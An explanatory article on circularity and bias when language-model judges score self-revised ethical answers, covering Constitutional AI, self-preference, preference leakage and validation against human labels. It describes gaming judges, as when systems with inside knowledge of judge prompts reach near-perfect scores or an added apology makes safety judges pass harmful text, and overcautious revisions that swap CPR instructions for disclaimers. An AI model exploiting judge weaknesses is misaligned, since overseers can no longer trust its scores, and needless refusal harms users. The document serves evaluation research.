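# Circularity when model judges evaluate self-revised ethical responses

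## How self-revised responses are written and scored

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive many requests that raise ethical questions, such as how to read a partner's messages or get even with a colleague. One way to improve the answers is to have the model criticise its first attempt and rewrite it. To find out whether the rewriting helped, developers may need to score thousands of answers. Human raters are slow and expensive, so a language model often does the scoring as well.

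A *model judge* is a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. The *critic* is the model that finds fault with a draft, or the prompt that tells that model what to look for. The judge and critic may have similar preferences, and sometimes they are the same model. A higher score for the revised answer may then reflect a better answer, or only one closer to what such models prefer. This problem is called *circularity* because the revision's score depends on preferences that the judge shares with the critic that shaped it.

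### The critique and revision loop

The best-known version of the loop comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends a made-up app. The researchers then prompt the model with a pre-written instruction to identify ways in which its response is harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Prompted again to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble. The researchers discard the draft and the critique and pair the new answer with the user's question, as though it had been the model's first response.

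All of this happens in one running conversation, so the model's input includes its draft when it writes the critique and its critique when it rewrites the draft. A *self-revision* is a response rewritten by the model that drafted it, following its own critique. Because a self-revision has the same format as a draft, it can be critiqued and revised again. Bai and colleagues repeated this loop four times on each of about 183,000 prompts. Each time, they drew a principle at random from a set of 16 about harm, which they called a constitution. They then trained a model to imitate the revisions.

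A revision can be less harmful than the draft even when the critique is flawed or missing. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, the large models' revisions scored almost as well for harmlessness. So a revision depends partly on the written instruction and partly on what the model already associates with a harmless answer. A judge can share either of these with the critic.

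### Who does what

The loop has three roles. A drafter writes the first answer, a critic finds fault with it, and a reviser writes the new version. Bai and colleagues used the same model for all three.

Training on the results adds other roles. A preference labeller compares pairs of responses and marks the better one in each pair, and training then pushes the model towards responses like the marked ones. In their second stage, Bai and colleagues used a separate language model as the labeller. They gave it a conversation, two possible responses and a principle, formatted as a multiple-choice question, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the labels. A checkpoint selector chooses among the copies of a model saved during training. A final judge scores the finished model for publication, a role that crowdworkers filled in the original constitutional AI work.

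Selecting checkpoints by a judge's scores can fit a system to that judge, even though selection changes nothing inside the model. Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good and that the judge's average error varies slightly from one to the next. The highest-scoring checkpoint is then the one with the most favorable error. If the same judge produces the published score on the same prompts, that score includes the error.

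### Kinds of scorer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main forms of model judging. A pairwise judge reads a request with two responses and names a winner or a tie, and these verdicts are used to calculate a win rate. The order of the responses affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 was consistent in only 65% of cases, so they ran both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. A rubric judge marks one response at a time against written criteria, sometimes with a reference answer. This takes less work when there are many systems to compare, but the marks may not reflect small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

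Both forms need human labels to estimate and correct their errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a comparison between two models is more fragile than a score for one. A correction that suits the first model's answers may not suit the second's. The same problem arises when comparing drafts with revisions, because the critique step is meant to make them differ.

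A harm classifier, often a language model with extra training for the task, sorts responses into harmful and harmless. Researchers use it to compute an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response. A preference model is trained on many comparisons between responses to give any response a numerical score. Those comparisons may come from people or from other models. Bai and colleagues scored revisions with preference models trained only on human comparisons, but they trained their final assistant with a preference model that combined human labels for helpfulness with model labels for harmlessness.

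Human raters are the remaining kind of scorer. They too work from instructions, and a change in those instructions can change which response wins.

### The part of a gain that is not real

Suppose that each response has a quality Q and that the judge's score is S = Q + e, where e is the judge's error on that response. Averaging over many prompts, and subtracting the drafts' average from the revisions', gives:

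measured gain = true gain + (average error on revisions − average error on drafts)

The term in brackets is the *differential judge error*. Drafts might have a true average of 5 out of 10, and revisions a true average of 6.

| Judge | Score for drafts | Score for revisions | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| One point too generous to everything | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
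| 0.8 too generous to revisions only | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 too harsh on revisions only | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

The judge that scores every answer one point too high overstates the quality of the answers but measures the improvement exactly. The judge that is generous only to revisions scores every draft correctly but reports nearly twice the true gain. It would have reported an improvement of 0.8 even if the revisions had been no better than the drafts.

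Circularity produces differential judge error when the critic and the judge both overvalue the same feature. For example, a judge might give half a point too much to any response that ends with a list of support services, and the critic might regularly ask for such a list. If 90% of the revisions and 10% of the drafts have one, the differential judge error is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 points. If the critic's requests don't affect whether a response includes a list, lists are about as common in revisions as in drafts, and the judge's error cancels out when the two are compared.

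A differential error can have causes other than circularity. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with lists that repeated the same points in other words, and both GPT-3.5 and an early Claude judged the padded version better in 91% of cases (GPT-4 did so in 9%). A judge with this weakness will tend to overrate revisions that are longer than their drafts, whatever the critic asked for.

Many evaluations of ethical responses use yes-or-no labels. With these labels, a judge can have the same error rates on drafts and revisions and still mismeasure the gain from revision. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the formula for the error. Applied to harm labels, the judge overstates the share of harmless responses in a group by α(1 − p) − βp, where p is the true share, α is the share of harmful responses that the judge passes, and β is the share of harmless responses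 that it flags. If α is 20% and β is 5% for both groups, and 30% of drafts and 70% of revisions are harmless, the judge overstates the harmless share by 12.5 points for drafts and 2.5 points for revisions, so it measures a true gain of 40 points as 30.

If a judge is equally accurate on original and revised responses, its errors shrink a gain but do not reverse it, so long as the judge does better than chance. Unequal accuracy can reverse a gain or exaggerate it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the example of a judge that recognises 90% of good responses and 95% of bad ones. If that 90% falls to 87% for the new version of a system, a true improvement of 2 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. By the same formula, a rise to 93% for revised responses would make the improvement appear as 3.65 points. Adding test prompts makes these estimates more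 precise but does not correct the error. Schultzberg names *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own text by more than the text's quality warrants, as one documented cause of unequal accuracy.

Crayton also found this kind of distortion in real data. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then received neutral or insistent follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled each response for unsupported claims. Its pooled F1 score was high, at 0.916 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). On 300 matched cases, its labels showed 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims after one insistent prompt than after the neutral one. A separate rater put the increase at 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. That rater was also a language model, so the 7-point gap measures disagreement between two automatic scorers,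 not error against the truth. The gap still shows that a good overall accuracy figure does not validate a comparison.

All of this arithmetic needs a stand-in for Q, called a *reference label*. This is a human rating, a verified answer or a program check that researchers compare with the judge's scores. Ethical responses seldom have an answer key, so their "true" quality always means quality by some stated standard. If researchers have reference labels for a sample of both drafts and revisions, they can estimate the differential error and use established methods to remove it from the result.

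### How close the judge is to the critic

The more a judge and critic have in common, the greater the risk that they share a preference. They have the most in common when a model scores its revision in the same conversation in which it wrote the critique. The judge then has the same parameters as the critic and also has the critique in its context, so the score may reflect whether the revision answers the critique rather than whether the response is good. Scoring in a new conversation with the same model removes the critique, but the model still tends to reward the same things.

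A judge from the same family is a different model from the same developer or lineage, usually with overlapping training data. *Family preference* is such a judge's tendency to favour text from its own family by more than quality warrants. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested for it in a panel where no model scored its own text, and found that in every family tested, responses got more support from the judge of their own family than from the other judges. Much of the effect was associated with how much probability the judge model assigned to the wording, which suggests that familiarity plays a large part.

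Judges from another developer have less in common with the critic, but they can still make the same mistakes. According to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), judges tend to disagree with human votes on the same comparisons, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

A preference model trained on human labels is more independent of the critic. Its preferences come from people, though it usually starts as a language model, and the labels introduce their own errors. Bai and colleagues suspected that their preference model rewarded evasive replies because the crowdworkers who labelled the data had probably favoured them. Human judges are the most independent of the critic, but they, like any other judge, become less so if researchers give them the critic's principles as a marking guide.

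Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) roughly measured how a judge's favour towards a model declines as the two become less closely related. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o or from Google's Gemini 1.5, then had related judges compare the resulting "students". Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student.

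| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures concern a judge and a writer of training data rather than a judge and a critic, and the older judges in the bottom row may simply have been less discriminating. Closeness also does not always produce favouritism. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3.3, each judging its own student, the score was about zero.

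### The roles in one study

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the constitutional method on Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3-8B, to test whether it works at that size. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions using a dataset of GPT-4 answers. The model then drafted, criticised and revised its answers to hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the results. Next, the model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the more harmless answer according to a principle from Anthropic's list. Zhang then trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices using direct preference optimization, which uses preferred and rejected answers without a separate preference model.

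| Role | Who or what filled it |
|---|---|
| Drafter, critic and reviser | Llama 3-8B, in one conversation |
| Labeller of training preferences | GPT-4o |
| Selector of checkpoints | None described |
| Final judge of helpfulness | MT-Bench, whose standard judge is GPT-4 |
| Final judge of harm | Not named |
| Check for degenerate text | Inspection of the outputs |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions from Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 normally marks each part out of 10, and the score is the average of all 160 marks. The constitutional model scored 5.46, compared with 6.05 for a baseline with instruction training only. Most of the loss came in the second part, where the average dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. A preference by GPT-4 for output shaped by a related model is unlikely to explain the fall, because GPT-4o had shaped only the constitutional model, so such a preference would have raised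 its score. But the score measures helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely neglects safety.

The most visible fault was that the finished model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to strings of repeated emojis in the revisions used as training data. The critic's principles concerned harm, and the emojis had passed through the revision loop. In a follow-up report, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang had another model clean the data and proposed measuring repetition by counting repeated word sequences, which doesn't depend on any model's preferences. The follow-up gives no scores on held-out prompts. Its main evidence is that the model's agreement with GPT-4o's choices rose from 32% to 68% of pairs during training. That shows how well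 the model learned GPT-4o's preferences, but the result would look the same if those preferences were mistaken.

The result for harm is the hardest to interpret. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42% on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful instructions, though the abstract of the 2025 paper attributes the reduction to MT-Bench, apparently by mistake. Zhang does not name the scorer used to classify responses as harmful, or its threshold, and neither can be inferred from the choice of prompt set. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), for instance, used the same collection with a fine-tuned classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench. It also sampled many answers to each instruction and kept the worst, which is a much harsher test than scoring a single answer.

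In the follow-up, Zhang plans to use GPT-4o as the harm classifier but does not say whether the 2025 study did. If it did, the same model chose the training preferences and graded the outcome. Li and colleagues measured a leakage score of 5.2% when the judge had only labelled preferences, compared with 23.6% when it had written the training answers, though they did not test harm. If the scorer was right about the baseline, it would have had to miss about four in ten of the new model's harmful responses for the whole improvement to be illusory, which seems unlikely. A smaller error could still account for part of the 29-point improvement, but its size can't be estimated without knowing what scored the responses.

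## Three views on using a model judge

Suppose GPT-4o did grade Zhang's model for harm after choosing the preferences used to train it. Some researchers would still accept the 29-point improvement if GPT-4o's harm labels had matched human labels on similar answers. Others would doubt it even then, because the training had pushed the model towards answers that GPT-4o prefers. A third view is that GPT-4o only needed to apply Anthropic's principles correctly, since the aim was to make the model follow those principles, whatever people might think of the result.

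### Checking the judge against people

On the first view, researchers can check a model judge like any other measuring instrument, by having people rate a sample of the responses and comparing the ratings. If the judge's ratings match a person's about as often as two people's ratings match each other, replacing the judge with a person would gain little. The judge's relation to the critic matters only if it leads to errors, and the comparison with people's ratings should reveal those errors.

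In the classic 2023 study using MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and a human rater chose the same answer in 85% of comparisons where neither declared a tie, while two human raters did so in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When raters saw a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The models are long out of date, but later studies also compared model judges against the rate of agreement between people.

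Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If people call 90% of responses harmless, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that passes everything.

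Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used kappa to check a judge of social behaviour in chatbots. They wrote a code that forbids chatbots from, for example, flattering users, claiming human experiences or offering themselves as a replacement for human company. They tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply broke a given rule. Six annotators from the research group labelled 90 of the replies, two people to each. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). Both kappas imply chance agreement of about 54%, so a lopsided mix of labels does not explain the high percentages.

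A second check used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall agreement was again fairly close, at 82.2% for the judge (κ = 0.65) and 86.7% between people (κ = 0.73). The results for single rules varied much more:

| Behaviour the rule forbids | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 95.0% (κ = 0.90) | 97.5% (κ = 0.95) |
| Expressing emotions | 85.0% (κ = 0.68) | 92.5% (κ = 0.84) |
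| Deferring to the user | 80.0% (κ = 0.57) | 70.0% (κ = 0.42) |
| Unrequested flattery | 90.0% (κ = 0.76) | 70.0% (κ = 0.44) |

With 20 replies per rule, one changed label can move the human figure by 5 points, but the gap for flattery is too large to dismiss. Someone who holds the first view can accept this result, which means researchers should validate a judge rule by rule and use people where it fails.

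For ratings on a scale, researchers often report *Pearson's r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas in which two values clash. In one, an athlete close to a record sees a rival collapse and must give up the record to help. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each response expressed a given value. On a sample of 150 responses, its ratings correlated with those of three students at an average of r = 0.748, and the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.760. The match is close, but these ratings don't measure how good a response is.

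A high r is also weak evidence against differential judge error. Suppose drafts and revisions are equally good on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. A judge overrates every revision by 0.8 points and makes no other errors. Its scores show a gain of 0.8 where there is none, but across an equal mix of drafts and revisions they correlate with true quality at 2/√(2² + 0.4²), or about 0.98. Agreement rates have the same weakness. If a judge disagrees with people on 13% of such a mix, and every disagreement is a harmful revision that it passes, it overstates the share of harmless revisions by 26 percentage points.

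The first view therefore needs people to label drafts and revisions separately, which neither of these 2026 checks did because neither study involved revisions. With such labels, the view can extend even to a model judging its own answers. According to hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), a page of practical advice on evaluation, this usually works because judging is a different task from answering. The page advises developers to give the judge a narrow yes-or-no question and adjust it until the judge matches human labels. They should then use labelled examples that they held back to measure what share of positive cases and what share of negative cases the judge recognises, and try another model only if the match stays poor.

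Schultzberg's example depended on the same two rates. If researchers know both rates for drafts and for revisions, they can correct the result whether the errors came from circularity or something else. But when a rate is near 90%, measuring its difference between drafts and revisions to within 3 points takes roughly 800 human-labelled responses of the relevant kind in each group, far more than the checks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o used.

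### Optimising towards the judge

The second view is that a judge similar to the critic cannot show that a revision is an improvement, even if the judge did well when researchers validated it. The critic's mistakes shape the revision, and a judge with the same preferences scores them as improvements.

Let the score again be quality plus error, S = Q + e, and suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If a revision loop selects responses for their high scores, error makes up a share 1 − r² of their score advantage, where r is the correlation between score and quality before selection. For an excellent judge with r = 0.9, that share is 19%. The judge that guided the selection would report the full advantage, while a second judge with unrelated errors would, on average, report only the 81% that comes from quality.

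Training can make this worse. A model that learns from its own output, or from another model's feedback on that output, may amplify the faults it began with, because nothing in the process marks them as faults. Researchers who train models on automatically generated labels have known of this danger for decades. Early experiments with model feedback on language models found more benefit than harm, so such loops do not always fail, but when they do, a scorer with the same faults may not detect the failure. One remedy is to let models write the critiques but leave the final judgement to a person.

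Much of the evidence for this view comes from research on search systems. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs that search a collection of documents and write a report on what they find. Human assessors had listed the key facts each report should contain, and a Llama model checked the reports against the list. The researchers gave versions of their program, Crucible, inside knowledge of this procedure. Some versions used the judge's prompts to discard sentences it would have rejected, and another received the assessors' facts in advance. Systems with this kind of knowledge could reach near-perfect scores. Some of the changes may also have improved the reports, but a high score could no longer be taken as evidence of that.

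This can happen without anyone cheating. Dietz and colleagues point out that developers may use a model or prompts similar to those used in the evaluation without knowing it. In self-revision, the overlap is often part of the design.

They also describe an earlier test by Clarke and Dietz of UMBRELA, a model judge that labels how relevant a document is to a query. The test compared the judge's ranking of search systems with a human ranking using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. For ordinary systems, tau was 0.89, so the rankings agreed on nearly 95% of pairs. When systems used the judge's labels to reorder their own results, tau fell to 0.63 across 60 systems and to 0.38 among the top ten, where the rankings agreed on only 69% of pairs. Human assessors confirmed that the reordering had improved the results, but the judge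 had become a poor guide to which system was best.

The low figure for the top ten suggests another weakness in validation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) warns that including weak systems inflates correlations with human rankings, because any judge can tell them from strong ones. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 agreed with people in about 70% of comparisons between closely matched models and in nearly all comparisons between very unequal ones. A draft and its revision come from the same model and may differ only slightly, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide.

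Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, calls the general process a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, often because it helps, and these systems differ from the ones used for validation. As an absurd extreme, Dietz imagines defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search formula, which would then get a perfect score. Dietz accepts model judges under certain conditions. The judge should be independent of the system, work through narrow questions that people can inspect, and rely on an answer key that a model could not have guessed. People should also recheck it in every round of development. Other safeguards, such as panels of judges or hidden labels, can themselves become parts of the system, but Dietz argues that human judgement cannot be built in and reused in the same way. A preference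 model is an attempt to do that, but it can only reproduce old judgements, so Dietz's point holds for new ones.

A closer parallel to self-revision is table recognition, in which a model transcribes tables into HTML. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a loop in which a judge's feedback guides each new attempt. The judge had no correct transcription to refer to, and it favoured the formatting conventions it had learned in training over those of the data. The safest choice was the first, unrevised attempt, and a steady average score could hide severe failures. Researchers could detect the mismatch because a table has a correct transcription, but they usually have no such check for an ethical response.

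Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, go further and question whether agreement with human ratings validates a judge at all. They borrow the social science distinction between reliability, which means giving stable results, and validity, which means capturing the intended concept. Agreement with human ratings supports a judge's validity only if those ratings are valid, and studies often define their criteria vaguely or in different ways. A judge may also reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to rate as many as 100% of them as safe, and others in which an added apology could make unsafe text seem harmless. The effect of apologies matters for self-revision because a critic may well ask for one, and the revision would then contain the misleading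 cue even though nobody had meant to fool the judge.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes the most radical version of this view, arguing that using a model to justify model output is circular in a way that calibration cannot remove. This goes too far, because if people label a random sample of the drafts and revisions under study, the estimate of the judge's error rests on their labels, and the judge only reduces how many labels the researchers need. The objection succeeds against a judge that has only been compared with other models. It also has force against a judge validated on responses written before anyone optimised responses to score well with it.

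### Adherence to a written standard

The first two views usually measure people's opinion of a response. A developer with a constitution may instead want to measure *adherence*, which is how far a response does what a written standard requires. Adherence can differ from quality as raters judge it by their own criteria, even when no one has made a mistake. For example, Huang and colleagues forbid unrequested flattery even though, as they note, users reliably reward it. A revision that removes the flattery may follow their standard better and please users less.

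A judge's error depends on what its score is meant to measure. Suppose a revision raises adherence from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale but lowers the average human rating from 7 to 6, and the judge's score rises by 3 points. That rise understates the gain in adherence by 1 point, but as an estimate of the change in human ratings it is 4 points too high and in the wrong direction.

According to the third view, the judge should use the critic's standard because adherence to that standard is the right target. If the critic follows a constitution and the judge follows different values, the judge will penalise revisions for complying with the constitution. Human ratings are not a neutral alternative either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that they are an unreliable gold standard, partly because annotators defer to authority and overlook misinformation. Outsiders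 can also read a published standard and hold the developer to it.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, turned this idea into a test. They argue that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own published guidelines when judged by another copy of itself. They took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and wrote 20 test prompts for each with help from GPT-4.1. Each developer's model then answered the prompts and judged the answers. Anthropic's model met its guidelines in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies made little difference.

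In this test, a low score is more informative than a high one. Because the judge is the developer's own model, the developer can't easily attribute a low score to the judge having different values. A high score may only mean that the model misunderstands the text in the same way when it answers and when it judges.

Even the low scores need careful interpretation. One of OpenAI's guidelines tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give generic advice, without detailing what the advice is for. Most models scored poorly on it. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had marked responses down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. The judges had followed the guideline's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

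Suppose a critic reads the guideline in the same way. It faults the CPR instructions, and the model replaces them with a disclaimer and a suggestion to take precautions. The judge's score goes up, but the person who asked is worse off, and the response no longer serves the purpose OpenAI wrote the rule for. The critic and judge share a standard, as the third view recommends, yet the score has risen for a response that is worse by any reasonable reading of that standard.

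The underlying problem is that a list of principles does not settle every case. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract principles from three collections of choices between two responses. They then asked various models which response in each pair a given principle favoured. When two different models both judged that the principle applied, they picked the same response 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.61.

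How to combine the principles was also unclear. A model that read the whole list and made its own decision matched a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. Rewriting the weaker principles raised this to 78%. Principles carefully drafted by a developer might do better than ones extracted by a model, but they can also conflict. The model applying them must then decide which comes first, so part of the standard comes from the model rather than the text. If the judge and the critic are the same model, the judge will resolve more of these cases as the critic did, whether or not the critic was right.

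People can also judge whether replies follow a constitution, so a developer can use both its constitution and human raters. In the second check by Huang and colleagues, the annotators worked from the same rule text as the judge, so their disagreement with Claude Opus 4.6 over flattery was about how to apply the rule. Judges from two other companies disagreed with the human labels in much the same way. The judges also disagreed with each other about a rule against tactics that prolong a conversation. Given identical instructions, GPT-5.4 found violations in 79.3% of replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%. The researchers had refined the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, which may explain part of the difference.

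The third view is right that an evaluation has to specify what it measures, and that a judge of adherence needs the text of the standard, but neither point implies that the judge should be the critic's model. The natural reference label for adherence is the judgment of the people who wrote the standard or are responsible for it, and researchers can validate a model judge against such labels as they would against any other human labels. However, raters who work from the critic's principles can tell only whether a revision follows those principles, not whether the principles are good.

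### Where the views part

Four questions of fact bear on the choice between these views:

1. Do model judges favour their own text beyond its quality? If they do, a judge that is also the critic adds error of its own, which human labels would have to remove. The third view can tolerate the preference only where the favoured text really does follow the standard better.
2. Does repeated self-critique raise scores more than quality? The second view predicts a gap that widens as the loop goes on. If a judge validated on first drafts stays accurate after several rounds of revision, the first view gains a good deal of support.
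3. How do human ratings of ethical responses compare with model ratings? The first view needs them to be close for the kinds of response that revision tends to produce, such as refusals. On the third view, some differences are to be expected, and a rater who dislikes a refusal that the constitution requires has not shown the judge to be wrong.
4. Are judges from other developers independent? Replacing the judge is the cheapest answer to the second view's objection, but it works only if the new judge does not make the same mistakes as the critic.

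## Whether model judges favour their own text beyond its quality

A model judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be right, because strong models often write the better answer. A test for self-preference therefore has to separate justified choices from favouritism. Researchers have tried several methods, and most of the apparent bias disappears under the stricter ones.

### From raw scores to a control group

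The simplest measure is the average score a judge gives its own answers minus the average it gives other models' answers. If each score is again quality plus error, this comes to:

raw difference = (quality of own answers − quality of others) + (error on own answers − error on others)

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.0 on average and other answers 6.5, when the true averages are 7.5 and 6.5. Of the 1.5-point difference in its scores, 1.0 point reflects better answers and 0.5 is self-preference, but the judge's scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

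Comparing two judges gives limited evidence of whether they favour their own text beyond its quality. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a 60% probability that its own summary is better than Llama's, and Llama assigns a 55% probability that its own is better, for the same pair of summaries. These add up to 115%, so at least one judge must be overrating its own text, but the comparison doesn't show which.

A stricter measure needs a reference label for each comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call theirs a gold judgment, and they named their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold one:

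DBG score = share of wins the judge gives its own answers − share the reference labels give them

In one of their tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and gave itself 52.3% of the wins. Llama judged the same pairs and gave Qwen 50.0%. The reference labels gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 percentage points. Qwen therefore slightly underrated itself, although it rated itself higher than Llama did.

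The reference labels came from a majority vote of three other models. As a check, people compared a large and a small Llama model's answers to 100 requests. People preferred the large model's answer 63% of the time and the three models preferred it 66% of the time, but the two sets of labels agreed on only 74% of the individual comparisons. Labels of this quality make DBG scores of two or three points, which are common in the study, hard to interpret.

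A DBG score also depends on how well matched the two models are. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the judge's chance of picking its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap, b is the bias and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). With b = 0.4, it is 10 points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but only 1.5 points when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3), because the judge would pick its own answer nearly every time even without bias.

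Weak judges cause the opposite problem, because random guessing can look like self-preference. Suppose a small model's answers should win 8% of comparisons on quality, but the model, as a judge, picks winners at random. Its answers then win half the comparisons, for a DBG score of 42 points, though anyone else's text would also win half. The smallest judge that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points.

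Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control group to deal with this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and recorded the probability that the judge picked its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability that the judge picked that one.

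excess preference = average of (probability of picking own worse answer − probability of picking another model's worse answer)

A judge that guesses picks its own worse answers and other models' worse answers about half the time each, so its excess preference is zero. When Roytburg and colleagues tested the half-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of request, it picked its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so its apparent bias came from guessing. The 14-billion-parameter version picked its own wrong answers to a knowledge test 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 47% of the time, an excess preference of about 13 percentage points.

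### Recognition and familiarity

The two best-known explanations of self-preference come from experiments that used less strict measures. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles that already had summaries by people. Each model saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, without being told who wrote them. In separate prompts, it had to pick the better summary and the one it had written.

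GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was a human summary, and for any two models, their preferences for their own text added up to more than 100%. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line, so the training process alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

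This is suggestive, but the experiment had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. The self-recognition and self-preference scores are also both averages of the model's confidence in its choices, and training made the models more confident. A model that became more decisive in general could score higher on both even if recognising its own text played no part in its preference for it.

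In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) compared models' choices with people's in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Eight models that had taken part served as judges. To measure each judge's bias, they calculated how often it agreed with people who preferred its own answer. They then subtracted how often it agreed with people who preferred another model's answer.

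Users had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They had preferred the other answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference, 0.52, was the largest among the eight models. Three of the weaker models had negative scores, meaning they judged their own answers more harshly.

The score of 0.52 is weaker evidence of self-preference than it appears. GPT-4 gave itself 89.9% of the wins (2,012 of 2,238), and users gave it 87.6%, so by the logic of the DBG score it overrated itself by only 2.3 percentage points. Mistaken user votes could also produce a high score. If GPT-4's answer was truly better in 95% of comparisons and users voted for the wrong answer 10% of the time, about two thirds of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a judge that was always right would score about 0.67.

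Wataoka and colleagues' explanation for self-preference relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it, and perplexity is:

perplexity = exp(−average of log probability per token)

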